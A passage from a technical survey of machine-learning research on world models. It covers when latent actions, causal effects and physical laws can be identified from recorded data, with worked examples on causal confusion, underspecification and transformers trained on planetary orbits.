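| Goal-directed, 1 frame apart | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| Goal-directed, 8 frames apart | 0.80 | 0.78 |
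| Goal-directed, 64 frames apart | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Recovery from goal-directed behaviour was partial at best, even though the arm and camera were the same. The controller's data broke several assumptions. The wrist spent much of its time near two positions, the joints changed at different rates, and some shoulder angles wrapped past a half-turn. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these contributed. The test images also showed Gaussian poses, which favoured the networks trained on such poses.

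The difference affected the arm's paths as well as the labels. Klindt and colleagues drew straight lines between start and goal images in each network's coordinates and checked which arm movements those lines represented. The movements were close to direct for the best Gaussian-trained network but took detours for the networks trained on goal-directed data.

### The rotation that remains

Even a perfect LeJEPA network can mix the hidden variables through a rotation. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup without moving a knife. If one learned variable combines the positions of the cup and the knife, changing it moves both. The mixed model predicts the scene just as well, so the rotation matters only when someone tries to change one variable at a time.

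No test of the outputs' distribution can detect the rotation, because a rotated Gaussian is the same Gaussian. Zheng and colleagues look instead at which parts of the observation each variable affects. Suppose z₁ affects sensors 1 and 2, and z₂ affects sensors 2 and 3, for a total of four links. After a 45° rotation, each new variable generally affects all three sensors, for a total of six. Zheng and colleagues prove that choosing the rotation with the fewest links recovers the original variables, up to order and sign, provided that no two variables affect exactly the same parts of the observation and the effects don't cancel.

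Raw video can easily violate the condition on footprints. A variable's footprint is the set of pixels it ever affects, so two objects that can each appear anywhere in the frame have the same footprint.

### Inferring actions that nobody recorded

Most online video has no record of the actions behind it, and latent action models are designed to infer them. An inverse model compares two frames and outputs a code, and a forward model uses the earlier frame and the code to predict the later one. The two models are trained together, and the code serves as the inferred action. Designers restrict the code so that it can't contain the whole later frame.

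Nothing in this training ties the code to what an agent did. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) gives the example of a video of a television that keeps changing channel. A viewer may be using a remote control, or the set may be broken. Either could produce the same kind of video, but if the viewer left, only the broken set would keep changing channel.

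Schur proves that recordings of several known people can settle such questions if all of them face the same television and affect it only through their actions. Suppose the channel changes in 10% of minutes when Ann watches and in 50% when Ben does. The channel may never change by itself, with Ann pressing the button in 10% of minutes and Ben in 50%. Or it may change by itself in 10% of minutes, with Ann never pressing and Ben pressing constantly, which raises the rate to 50%. Schur's method chooses the explanation in which actions make the least difference, here the second. The guarantee requires sufficiently diverse behaviour. With two possible actions, one person must always press and another never press.

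Camera motion is another source of ambiguity. Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* that different combinations of an agent's action and other movements can produce the same change in the image. Against a plain background, a gripper that moves three pixels to the right looks the same as one that moves five while the panning camera shifts everything two pixels to the left. Both explanations predict the same frame but place the gripper at different positions on the table.

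Other people and moving backgrounds usually cause their own visible changes in a video, but a latent action model's code may describe those changes instead of the agent's. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) proves that a simple linear version of these models performs principal component analysis, which keeps whatever varies most. If a robot's motion contributes a variance of 1 to the image and an unrelated background contributes 4, a code with room for one number describes the background.

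Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, explain why the training score rewards this. A new background appears only in the later frame, so the forward model can't predict it unless the code describes it. They demonstrated the leak with robot videos edited to show the same movement by different robot bodies. They gave the inverse model an earlier frame with one body and a later frame with another. The forward model then produced a picture resembling the body in the later frame, so the code described the robot's appearance as well as its movement. Such a code reproduces the original clip well but gives wrong predictions when reused as an action in a different scene. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) therefore treats accurate reconstruction as weak evidence of control.

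A background that moves in step with the agent is harder still, because a code for one then helps predict the other. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested simulated walking and running with background videos, camera shake and colour changes. They found that restricting the code could make it worse, since the background may be easier to encode than the action. Expanding the code from 128 to 8,192 numbers, along with other changes, made the true actions about eight times easier to recover. A small amount of action-labelled data helped further.

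*Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the confusion directly on four tasks of this kind. The researchers froze either the agent or the background and recorded how much the code changed. The table also gives the average score of controllers that learned from the codes, with true action labels used to translate codes into movements.

| Method | Background's share of the code's response | Average control score |
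|---|---|---|
| LAPO, which predicts pixels | 76% | 0.21 |
| LAOM, which predicts learned features | 40% | 0.34 |
| Agent-State LAM, the new method | 9% | 0.62 |

A new method compresses each frame into a short description and trains that description to distinguish the frame from its neighbours. Features that persist, such as scenery and the robot's colour, don't help with this, but changes in the robot's pose do. The method relies on the robot's pose being the most distinctive change between frames. A person moving through the scene could also distinguish the frames, so the description could capture that person's movement instead.

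In ordinary online video, it may not even be clear whose actions the code should describe. Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, found that their codes captured events such as a person entering the room, and that many described changes at a particular place in the camera's view. Still, after a small controller learned to translate known actions into codes, the model planned robot movements about as well as models trained with action labels.

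Some ambiguities concern only the names of the actions. In an example from *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025), code 1 means "left" in one state and "right" in another. The forward model also receives the current frame, so its predictions are unaffected, but a translator that receives only the code would send the robot the wrong way. Lachapelle proves that each code keeps one meaning across states if, among other conditions, each action's effect varies continuously with the state and the states in which people take that action form one connected region. The proof assumes that the current frame and the action fully determine the next frame, which excludes independently moving backgrounds.

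Lachapelle also describes how the code can become useless. If the person in the video always does the same thing in the same situation, the forward model can predict the next frame from the current one alone. The code can then stay constant without reducing accuracy, and the video contains no evidence of what a different action would have done.

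## Predicting the effects of actions the record does not show

Suppose a log lists every state and action correctly, so a model doesn't have to decode states from pixels or guess actions. The model can then learn what usually follows each action. The outcome may be different if someone else chooses the action, because the original actor's reasons for choosing it may also have affected what happened.

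### One log, three explanations

A factory log notes every minute whether a pump is running (X = 1) and whether a valve is open (Y = 1). Each is on half the time, and the two match in 80% of the entries:

P(1, 1) = P(0, 0) = 0.4 and P(1, 0) = P(0, 1) = 0.1.

At least three ways of wiring the factory produce this log:

- The pump controls the valve. X is a coin flip, and Y copies it 80% of the time.
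- The valve controls the pump. Y is a coin flip, and X copies it 80% of the time.
- A hidden timer controls both. The timer is a coin flip, X always copies it, and Y copies it 80% of the time.

Under all three wirings, the valve is open in 80% of the minutes when the pump is running, but what happens when an engineer overrides one of the machines depends on the wiring.

| Wiring | Valve open after the engineer starts the pump | Pump running after the engineer opens the valve |
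|---|---|---|
| Pump controls valve | 80% | 50% |
| Valve controls pump | 50% | 80% |
| Timer controls both | 50% | 50% |

Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes the two kinds of question. P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is the fraction of minutes in which the valve was open, among those when the pump happened to be running. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the probability that the valve is open after someone sets the pump running from outside.

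Timing can rule out some explanations. If the valve always moved a second after the pump, it could not be controlling the pump, but a timer could still control both with different delays. Similarly, in a log of states and actions, the next state cannot have caused the action before it, but something unrecorded may have influenced both.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) sorts questions into three layers: seeing (if the pump is running, is the valve likely to be open?), doing (will the valve open if we start the pump?) and imagining (would the valve have opened yesterday if we had started the pump then?). It represents a system by a structural causal model, in which each recorded variable has an equation that computes its value from other variables and from unrecorded background factors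 that vary at random. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged.

Their causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every causal model, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some question in the layer above unanswered. Here, "almost every" means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception, just as a dart has zero probability of landing exactly on a given line.

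There are exceptions, but only when experiments are used to answer questions about what would have happened. If X is a coin flip and Y always copies it, for example, experiments settle every such question. But the distribution of the observations never determines the results of all interventions, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also states.

The proof constructs a rival model for any given model. If some variables in the given model depend on each other, the rival has a single hidden factor that sets all of them, so intervening on one does not change the others. If the variables are unrelated, the rival includes an effect that does not appear in the log.

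Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of such a concealed effect. Half of all patients receive a treatment, half recover, and the two are uncorrelated. The treatment may do nothing, or a quarter of the patients may be people who would recover only with the treatment but don't receive it. In the second case, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%. So a lack of correlation in a record doesn't show that an action has no effect.

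The theorem implies that at least one interventional question stays open, but not necessarily all of them, and Bareinboim and colleagues stress that it doesn't rule out causal inference from records. Assumptions can make the open questions answerable. In another of their examples, a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. With a certain drug, all the resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors tend to prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have.

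| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Survival in the record | 74% | 32% |
| Survival if the same rule applied to everyone | 25% | 40% |

The drug looks helpful in the record because doctors mostly gave it to people it would help, but giving it to everyone would cause serious harm.

If the record includes blood pressure, an analyst can recover the 25%. About 23.75% of the patients have high blood pressure, and all of those who took the drug survived. Among treated patients without high blood pressure, 1.6% survived. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the population gives

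0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25.

This calculation assumes that, among patients with the same blood pressure, nothing that affects survival also influenced the prescription. No one can confirm this from the record. If doctors also relied on an impression they never wrote down, the calculation could give the wrong answer.

In real hospital data, the quantities needed for such an adjustment may be impossible to determine. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) studies records in which a patient's hidden biological state and the hospital's practices both affect what staff write down. It proves that such records can be insufficient to determine even how that state correlates with outcomes. In those cases, the effect of changing the state is also undetermined.

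### A controller that is too consistent

Kori and Russo list conditions under which a prediction learned from recorded actions can count as the effect of acting. The outcome recorded after an action must be the one that deliberately choosing that action would produce. Every action must have some chance of occurring in every state. Finally, either someone chose the actions at random, or nothing unrecorded influenced both the action and the outcome.

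A hidden timer violates the last condition. The next example has no hidden causes at all and fails because the record lacks variety.

Let z be the number of degrees by which a room is above its target temperature, and let u be the setting of a machine that heats the room when u is positive and cools it when u is negative. The temperature follows

z′ = a·z + b·u,

where z′ is the next value of z. While the log was running, a controller always chose u = −0.8z. Substituting this gives z′ = (a − 0.8b)z, and the log shows z′ = 0.5z. Every pair with a = 0.5 + 0.8b therefore fits perfectly.

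| a | b | Prediction under the old controller | Prediction for z = 1, u = 0 | Prediction for z = 1, u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5z | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.5z | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5z | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the machine does nothing and the room cools by itself. The log is consistent even with a negative b, which would mean the machine cools the room when it should heat it.

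The right action for a planner depends on which row is true. To bring the room from z = 1 to its target in one step, the planner should choose u = −a/b, which is −1.8 in the first row and −2.8 in the second. If the first row is true and the planner uses the second, the room ends up at z = −0.5, which is as far below the target as the old controller would have left it above.

Nothing in this example is random, so the problem is not statistical. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) likewise treats deterministic models that agree on an entire history but disagree about an intervention as a small-scale case of the causal hierarchy theorem.

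The log would become informative if the controller sometimes departed from its rule. Suppose u = −0.8z + σε, where ε is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 and σ sets the size of the departures. The actions then vary in ways the current state does not explain, which is called excitation. The predictions in the first two rows differ by 0.25σε. The average squared difference is 0.0625 when σ = 1 but only 0.000625 when σ = 0.1, so small departures leave the two rows nearly tied.

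### Two conditions for learning what actions do

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this for a learner that sees neither z nor the rules of motion. The learner receives observations x = g(z), where g is unknown but reversible, together with the actions. The hidden state follows

z′ = Az + Ba + noise,

where a is now a list of actions and A and B are matrices. A LeJEPA-style network turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network predicts the next list from the current one and the action.

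The theorem needs two quantities to be positive:

γ = λ_min(R) − λ_max(R)²
ρ = λ_min(average covariance of a given z)

R is the covariance matrix of the predictable part of the next state, Az + Ba, and λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of a matrix. Since every hidden variable has variance 1, the eigenvalues of R are the shares of the variance that the learner can predict in different directions. For a curved function of the state, the predictable share is at most λ_max(R)². If the eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0.5, then γ = 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14, and the learner avoids curved functions because they are harder to predict, as in LeJEPA. If they are 0.6 and 0.3, γ is negative and the guarantee no longer holds.

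The condition on ρ requires the recorded actions to vary in every direction even when we know the state. The room's original controller has ρ = 0.

When both are positive, every network that reaches the lowest possible loss recovers the hidden state up to a rotation or reflection. It also predicts the average result of every action in every state, including combinations far outside the record's usual range. This extrapolation depends on the linear equation for z′ and on the Gaussian noise, which gives every action some chance of occurring.

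Real training never quite reaches the lowest loss, and a small ρ then becomes costly. Zhang and colleagues show this by construction. They take the correct predictor and add an error of

√(δ/ρ) × (the action's departure from its average in that state),

measured along the direction in which the recorded actions vary least. In the record this departure has variance ρ, so the average squared error is δ. For actions with the same averages but a variance of 1, the error is δ/ρ. If the recorded actions contain exploration noise of size σ, then ρ = σ² and the error becomes δ/σ². With σ = 0.1, an error of 0.001 on recorded behaviour goes with an error of 0.1 on other actions.

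The factor of 100 describes one possible predictor. Others could be worse, and training need not produce that particular error. When σ = 0, a predictor can have no error on the record and still be wrong about other actions by any amount.

To see what training produces, Zhang and colleagues simulated worlds with two hidden variables and two-dimensional actions, and disguised the state with four nonlinear maps. Each network learned from 100,000 transitions. They raised σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 while keeping the total spread of the actions constant, so only the share of that spread not explained by the state changed.

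At σ = 0, the networks predicted the recorded actions accurately but made large errors on a broader set of random actions. They also failed to separate the effect of the state (A) from that of the action (B). These errors shrank as σ rose. The networks recovered the hidden state well at every noise level, so the errors came from the missing variation in the actions, not from a poor representation.

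The errors also affected planning. A planner used each network to predict where 210 six-step action sequences would end, then executed the one predicted to end closest to a goal. Its average distance from the goal fell sharply as σ rose and was almost zero at high noise. In another experiment, the errors changed smoothly as γ passed through zero, which suggests that the condition on γ is sufficient but not strictly necessary. All the simulated worlds obeyed the theorem's linear equation. The motion of a robot hand that touches, drops or breaks things does not follow that equation, and such a robot may need to try actions in many more situations.

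### Whose fault was it?

When an agent's plan turns out badly, its designers want to know whether to improve the world model or the planner that uses it. *Dual-Frontier* proves that the agent's own record may not be enough to tell them which.

A machine has three buttons. Button A never pays, button B pays $1 with some probability p, and button C always pays $1. An agent's world model predicts that none of the buttons pays. The agent's planner compares only A and B, and chooses A if they tie. So the agent presses A forever and earns nothing, and its world model correctly predicts the result of every press.

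The agent earns $1 less per round than it would by pressing C. With a perfect world model, the same planner would have pressed B whenever p was above zero, and earned p dollars on average. The world model therefore accounts for p dollars of the loss, and the planner, which never considers C, accounts for the other 1 − p. Pressing A reveals nothing about p, however often the agent does it. *Dual-Frontier* proves that any method of dividing the loss between the world model and the planner from such a record has a worst-case average error of at least half the loss, which is no better than always answering "half each".

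The accompanying experiment used 400 pairs of small simulated worlds. The worlds in each pair had the same learned model and record but differed in the effect of one untried action. The researchers' method attributed the failure correctly in 50.25% of cases when it used only the record, which is chance level, and in all cases when it had evidence about the untried action.

### Imitators that copy the wrong cause

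An imitator learns to act by predicting what an expert did, and it can fit the expert's record using the wrong cue. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The driver brakes because of a pedestrian, but an imitator that can see the dashboard may learn to brake because the light is on.

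The wrong rule can score very well. Suppose a log of 1,000 frames contains five episodes of braking, each 20 frames long, and the brake light lags the pedal by one frame. "Brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of each episode and the frame after its end, so it makes ten errors and is 99% accurate. But when the imitator drives, the light is off at the start and only braking can turn it on, so the imitator never brakes.

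De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated control tasks and video games. When they added the expert's previous action to the imitator's input, it still predicted the expert's choices well on held-out recordings but performed worse when it acted on its own. A larger log of the same driver would not reliably help, because the pedal and the light would still change together. Solving the problem requires letting the imitator drive, or querying the expert about cases in which one changes without the other.

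### Treating one's own actions as evidence

A different problem arises when a model of someone else's behaviour is used to choose actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Each box holds the prize half the time. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The record shows only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

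A model trained on this record learns, correctly, that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds a prize. Now the model has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is. It samples box 1. If it then treats this choice like any other recorded action, it calculates

P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1,

because in the record only someone who knew that the prize was in box 1 ever opened it. The true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, since the model has taken its own coin flip as evidence about the world.

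The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. Let θ be the location of the prize, a the action and o what the box turns out to contain. The usual update after seeing both is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a).

For an action that the model chose itself, the correct update drops the middle factor:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

This leaves the probability of a prize at one half until the box is opened. The model can then learn from whether a frog or a prize appears. A model can learn from the effects of its own actions, but not from the fact that it chose them.

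Applying the remedy requires knowing the causal order. Suppose a host waits to see which box the player opens, then puts the prize in it. The record of boxes and prizes would look the same, but now any choice would guarantee a prize. So the record alone is not enough to determine whether the model's confidence is justified.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined fast-food chatbot that guesses cheeseburgers are on the menu, then treats its guess as information about the menu. The same mistake can occur when a user asks a model to act as someone who achieves a given result. If the model conditions on "the player won", it acts as if the prize's location were known.

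The delusion disappears when the model can observe everything that guided the expert. If a label on the table shows where the prize is, conditioning on the action and intervening on it give the same prediction. Observations that indirectly reveal the expert's situation have much the same effect, so the delusion causes less error in many practical tasks.

### Predicting what a gene does

Cell biology offers a large-scale test of whether a model can learn the effects of interventions from records of undisturbed systems. Researchers have trained large neural networks on the gene activity of millions of individual cells, most of them unmanipulated. Laboratories can switch chosen genes on or off and measure how the activity of other genes changes. If the networks have learned how genes control one another, they should predict these changes well.

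*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five such pretrained networks and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods. One test used cells in which a laboratory had activated 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. After further training on all the single activations and half of the pairs, the networks predicted the other pairs. Every network had a larger error than a simple method that added up the changes each gene of a pair had caused on its own.

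The networks also failed to consistently beat either a linear model or a method that always predicted the average response on genes not perturbed in the training data. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then gave the linear model descriptions of genes learned from different sources. Descriptions learned from other perturbation experiments helped more than those learned from the large collections of mostly undisturbed cells, which helped only slightly more than random numbers.

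We would expect that difference if observing a system and acting on it provide different information. It doesn't prove this, because the networks may have failed for other reasons, such as noisy measurements or too little perturbation data for the final training.

The choice of score matters too. In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller, Mejia and colleagues (2025) argue that common scores often can't distinguish a good prediction from an uninformative one. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 genes respond to a perturbation, each by one unit. Predicting no change gives a total squared error of 10. A model that predicts all ten responses exactly but is off by 0.1 on each of the other 990 genes has an error of 9.9. The scores are nearly equal, though only the second prediction identifies the genes that respond. With scores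 adjusted to avoid this problem, Miller and colleagues found that deep-learning models did beat the simple baselines.

The objection weakens the claim that the networks had learned nothing useful about perturbations. But the models in these comparisons also trained on perturbation experiments, so the objection does not show that they learned anything useful about perturbations from undisturbed cells. Both papers cover models available by 2025, so neither establishes what newer ones can do.

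### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) infer what an agent must have learned by looking at what it can do, rather than at the records it learned from. They prove that anyone who can give an agent enough different goals and watch which actions it chooses can extract a world model from those choices.

A robot's choices can reveal the unknown probability P that its gripper succeeds. We tell the robot to attempt 100 grasps and offer it two ways to win. It can press a red button first and then succeed at most k times, or press a blue button first and then succeed more than k times. A competent robot presses the button that gives it the better chance of winning. With k = 90 it should press red unless its gripper is excellent, and with k = 5 it should press blue unless its gripper is terrible. If it switches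 from blue to red near k = 30 as k increases, P is about 0.3. The same procedure works for every action in every state.

The theorem applies to an agent whose chance of achieving any goal with up to n successive steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The extracted probability P̂ then satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for n = 51 and 0.011 for n = 5,001. So an agent that is good at longer tasks must contain a more accurate model. However, the relative error can be large for rare events, where P is small.

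The proof assumes that the world has finitely many states, that its rules don't change, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the agent sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose at random, so an agent can't avoid learning the world by randomising. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough. The result does not apply to agents that care only about the next state. Richens and colleagues construct one that behaves optimally whatever the transition probabilities are, so its choices carry no information about them.

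An earlier theorem concerns changes in the world rather than in the goal. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider agents whose decisions, such as a diagnosis, don't alter the variables they are judging. They prove that an agent that keeps deciding well after a large enough range of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model. This requires more knowledge than pursuing many goals in an unchanged world. In the factory, an agent could achieve its goals without knowing whether the pump moves the valve or the valve moves the pump within the same minute, but it would need to know this to predict the valve's position after an engineer has forced the pump on.

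Neither theorem implies that a record can produce such an agent. Combined with the ties in this section, they imply that a record sometimes cannot guarantee one. Suppose two worlds produce the same record, but an untried action succeeds with probability 0.1 in one and 0.9 in the other. A learner with only the record cannot determine which world it is in, so it might return the same agent in either. Richens and colleagues' procedure extracts a single estimate of the probability from that agent. If the agent met the standard of n = 51 and δ = 0.1 in both worlds, the estimate would have to be within 0.063 of both 0.1 and 0.9, which is impossible. Any agent the learner returns therefore falls short of the standard in at least one of the two worlds.

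Richens and Everitt similarly conclude that an agent can adapt to certain changes in the inputs or labels only if the training data identify the causal relations between them. The joint distribution of pump and valve does not identify the causal relation between the two.

An agent can still be competent in the world it happens to be in. Its training method may favour the right model by luck or good design, or the agent may have information from elsewhere, such as other datasets or written reports of experiments. Its competence would then show that it contains a good world model, but not that the record determined that model.

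The experiment by Richens and colleagues did not have this problem, because the agent learned from a log of random actions in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. A long enough log of this kind covers every action in every state, so it determines all the transition probabilities. As the log grew, the agent coped with longer tasks and the model extracted from it became more accurate. The extraction worked well on average even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. A log of one skilled operator who always does the same thing in the same situation would be a much harder test. Richens and colleagues expect that in domains too complex to model in advance, agents will have to learn partly while acting.

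## How a learning algorithm chooses among models that fit equally well

Many pairs of a and b fitted the log of the room's overly consistent temperature controller, but a program trained on that log would return only one. Which pair it returned would depend on its inductive bias, which comes from the model's architecture, the way the data are encoded, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) and the random seed.

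### One equation, four answers

Two sensors in the same place showed only that the strengths of two sources, x₁ and x₂, add up to 4. Suppose we look for the strengths by gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks. It starts from a guess and repeatedly changes it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The error is (x₁ + x₂ − 4)², which is equally sensitive to both strengths, so every step changes them by the same amount and the difference between them stays at its starting value.

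| Training choice | Answer (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|
| Start from (0, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Start from (1, −1) | (3, 1) |
| Start from (0, 0), but store the first strength in units twice as large | (3.2, 0.8) |
| Same start and units, but change both stored numbers by equal steps | (2.67, 1.33) |

All four answers fit perfectly. The second row uses a different random seed, which sets the starting point. In the third, the program stores w = x₁/2 and fits 2w + x₂ = 4, which makes x₁ move four times as fast as x₂. The last row uses a different optimiser, similar to popular methods such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight. Architecture can also determine the answer. A program that can represent only solutions with x₁ = 3x₂ returns (3, 1) from any starting point.

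No method of choosing is best for every possible world. This is the "no free lunch" theorem, published by David Wolpert in 1996. Suppose a question has eight possible inputs, each with the answer yes or no, and the record covers six of them. There are four ways to fill in the other two answers. If all four are equally likely, every learner gets one of the two right on average, whether it prefers simple patterns, prefers complicated ones or tosses a coin. A learner can beat chance on the missing answers only if some ways of filling them in are more likely than others and its bias favours the likelier ones.

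### Same test score, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its current name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data but behave differently on other kinds of data.

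One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Infected people infect others at a rate β and recover at a rate γ. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows as

e^((β − γ)t),

so early case counts determine little more than the difference between the two rates. With β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1 per day, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak. With β = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, early growth is the same but the peak is about 1.5%. A program that fits the first weeks may return either, depending on where its search starts.

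D'Amour and colleagues also retrained working systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only details such as the random seed. The retrained versions did about equally well on ordinary test data, but in every application the researchers examined, they differed on stress tests, such as tests on altered images or on particular groups of patients.

This variation between retrained networks distinguishes underspecification from a more familiar failure. Doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, and a network trained on their photographs can learn to treat the ink as a sign of cancer. Because the ink helps predict the diagnosis in those photographs, we would expect every retrained network to use it. In an underspecified problem, a network that relies on the right features can score as well as the others, but nothing in the training procedure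 favors it.

Later work searches for the alternatives deliberately. Statisticians call the models whose error falls below a chosen threshold a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Retraining with new seeds may explore only a small part of this set, as the ten networks that agreed about plants' share of evaporation showed. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, therefore train several networks together and penalise any pair that responds to the same changes in an image. For networks f₁ and f₂, the penalty is

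cos²(∇f₁, ∇f₂),

where ∇f lists how strongly the network's output depends on each pixel. It is zero when the two lists are perpendicular. If birds in the training photographs always appear against greenery, for instance, one network can rely on the bird's shape and another on the background. A second penalty discourages sensitivity to changes that don't occur in natural images, since otherwise the networks could differ only in their response to meaningless specks.

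Teney and colleagues used this method to obtain three networks that gave the same answers to most questions about a set of pictures but relied on different parts of each picture. Choosing among them requires outside information, such as knowing that the label refers to the bird in each picture, because more test pictures of the same kind would not show which network to use.

### Good orbits and nonsensical forces

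Planetary motion is a good test of inductive bias because we know which model is right. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so each position became a pair of symbols. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots, to predict the next symbols in the sequence. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction.

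To find out whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics or something else, Vafa and colleagues devised an "inductive bias probe", which measures how a trained network generalises from a little new data. It has four steps:

1. Choose a candidate world model, which assigns a state to every input.
2. Invent a small dataset in which the answers depend only on the state.
3. Train the network a little further on this dataset, which is called fine-tuning, and record its answers for other inputs.
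4. Repeat with many invented datasets, and check whether inputs with the same state get the same answers and inputs with different states get different ones.

If a counter starts on the first of five squares, the moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both leave it on the second. If a network learns that the answer for the first sequence is "yes", and its bias matches the true state, it should also answer "yes" for the second sequence.

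For the orbits, the state consisted of relative positions, velocities and masses. The researchers used 100 invented datasets of 100 examples each. The network often produced similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force of gravity on a planet, then used symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas, to find a law that matched its predictions. The search found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and all were wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A simple method that received the true states and the same training forces led to Newton's law for all five samples.

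### Is a planet's mass in the record at all?

The force on a planet of mass m at a distance r from a star of mass M is

F = GMm/r².

Dividing the force on the planet by its mass m gives its acceleration, GM/r², which doesn't depend on m. In their main simulation, Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another and treated the star's movement as negligible, so a planet ten times as heavy would follow the same orbit, although the force on it would be ten times as large. The recorded positions would be identical for both planets, so no learner could work out the force from them.

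This may have lowered the network's score on the probe, because the states used for comparison included masses that can't be inferred from the positions. The effect was probably small, though, because the planets had at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass. Unless the researchers rescaled the variables, such small masses would barely have affected the invented answers.

The tie doesn't explain the poor force predictions. For the planets of our own solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the mass. In the search for a law, they gave the network two correct forces from every test system. One is enough for someone who knows Newton's law, because the masses stay the same throughout an orbit:

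F₂ = F₁(r₁/r₂)².

If the force is 8 units at a distance of 1, it must be 2 units at a distance of 2.

Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies then move noticeably around their common centre, and the lighter one has the larger orbit, so their positions do reveal their masses. The formula search still returned a wrong law, F ∝ m₁/e^r. The network had the necessary information in these tests but did not use it correctly.

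A different architecture succeeded with real data. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) describes a network trained on 30 years of trajectories of the Sun, the planets and their large moons, which pull on one another. The researchers recovered both Newton's law of gravitation and the masses of these bodies. But they had built Newton's second and third laws of motion into the network, so it had to learn only how the force depends on mass and distance.

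### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for weaker assumptions that would also work. They changed three things about the transformer.

The first was the encoding, which presents the 7,000 bins to a new network as unrelated symbols, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. The network that Vafa and colleagues released had learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear formula to read coordinates from its internal representation of each bin, they got an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly can hardly calculate a distance, let alone a force that depends on the square of that distance.

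In a simpler experiment with one-dimensional waves, the quality of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training symbols. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

This created another problem, because small errors built up when the network made new predictions from its own earlier ones. Simulated planets fell into the star or flew into space. The second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With the best level of noise, this network predicted orbits more accurately than the best network with bins.

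The network represented forces precisely only after the third change, which limited how many past positions it could use. The table shows how well a linear formula could recover two kinds of quantity from inside the network.
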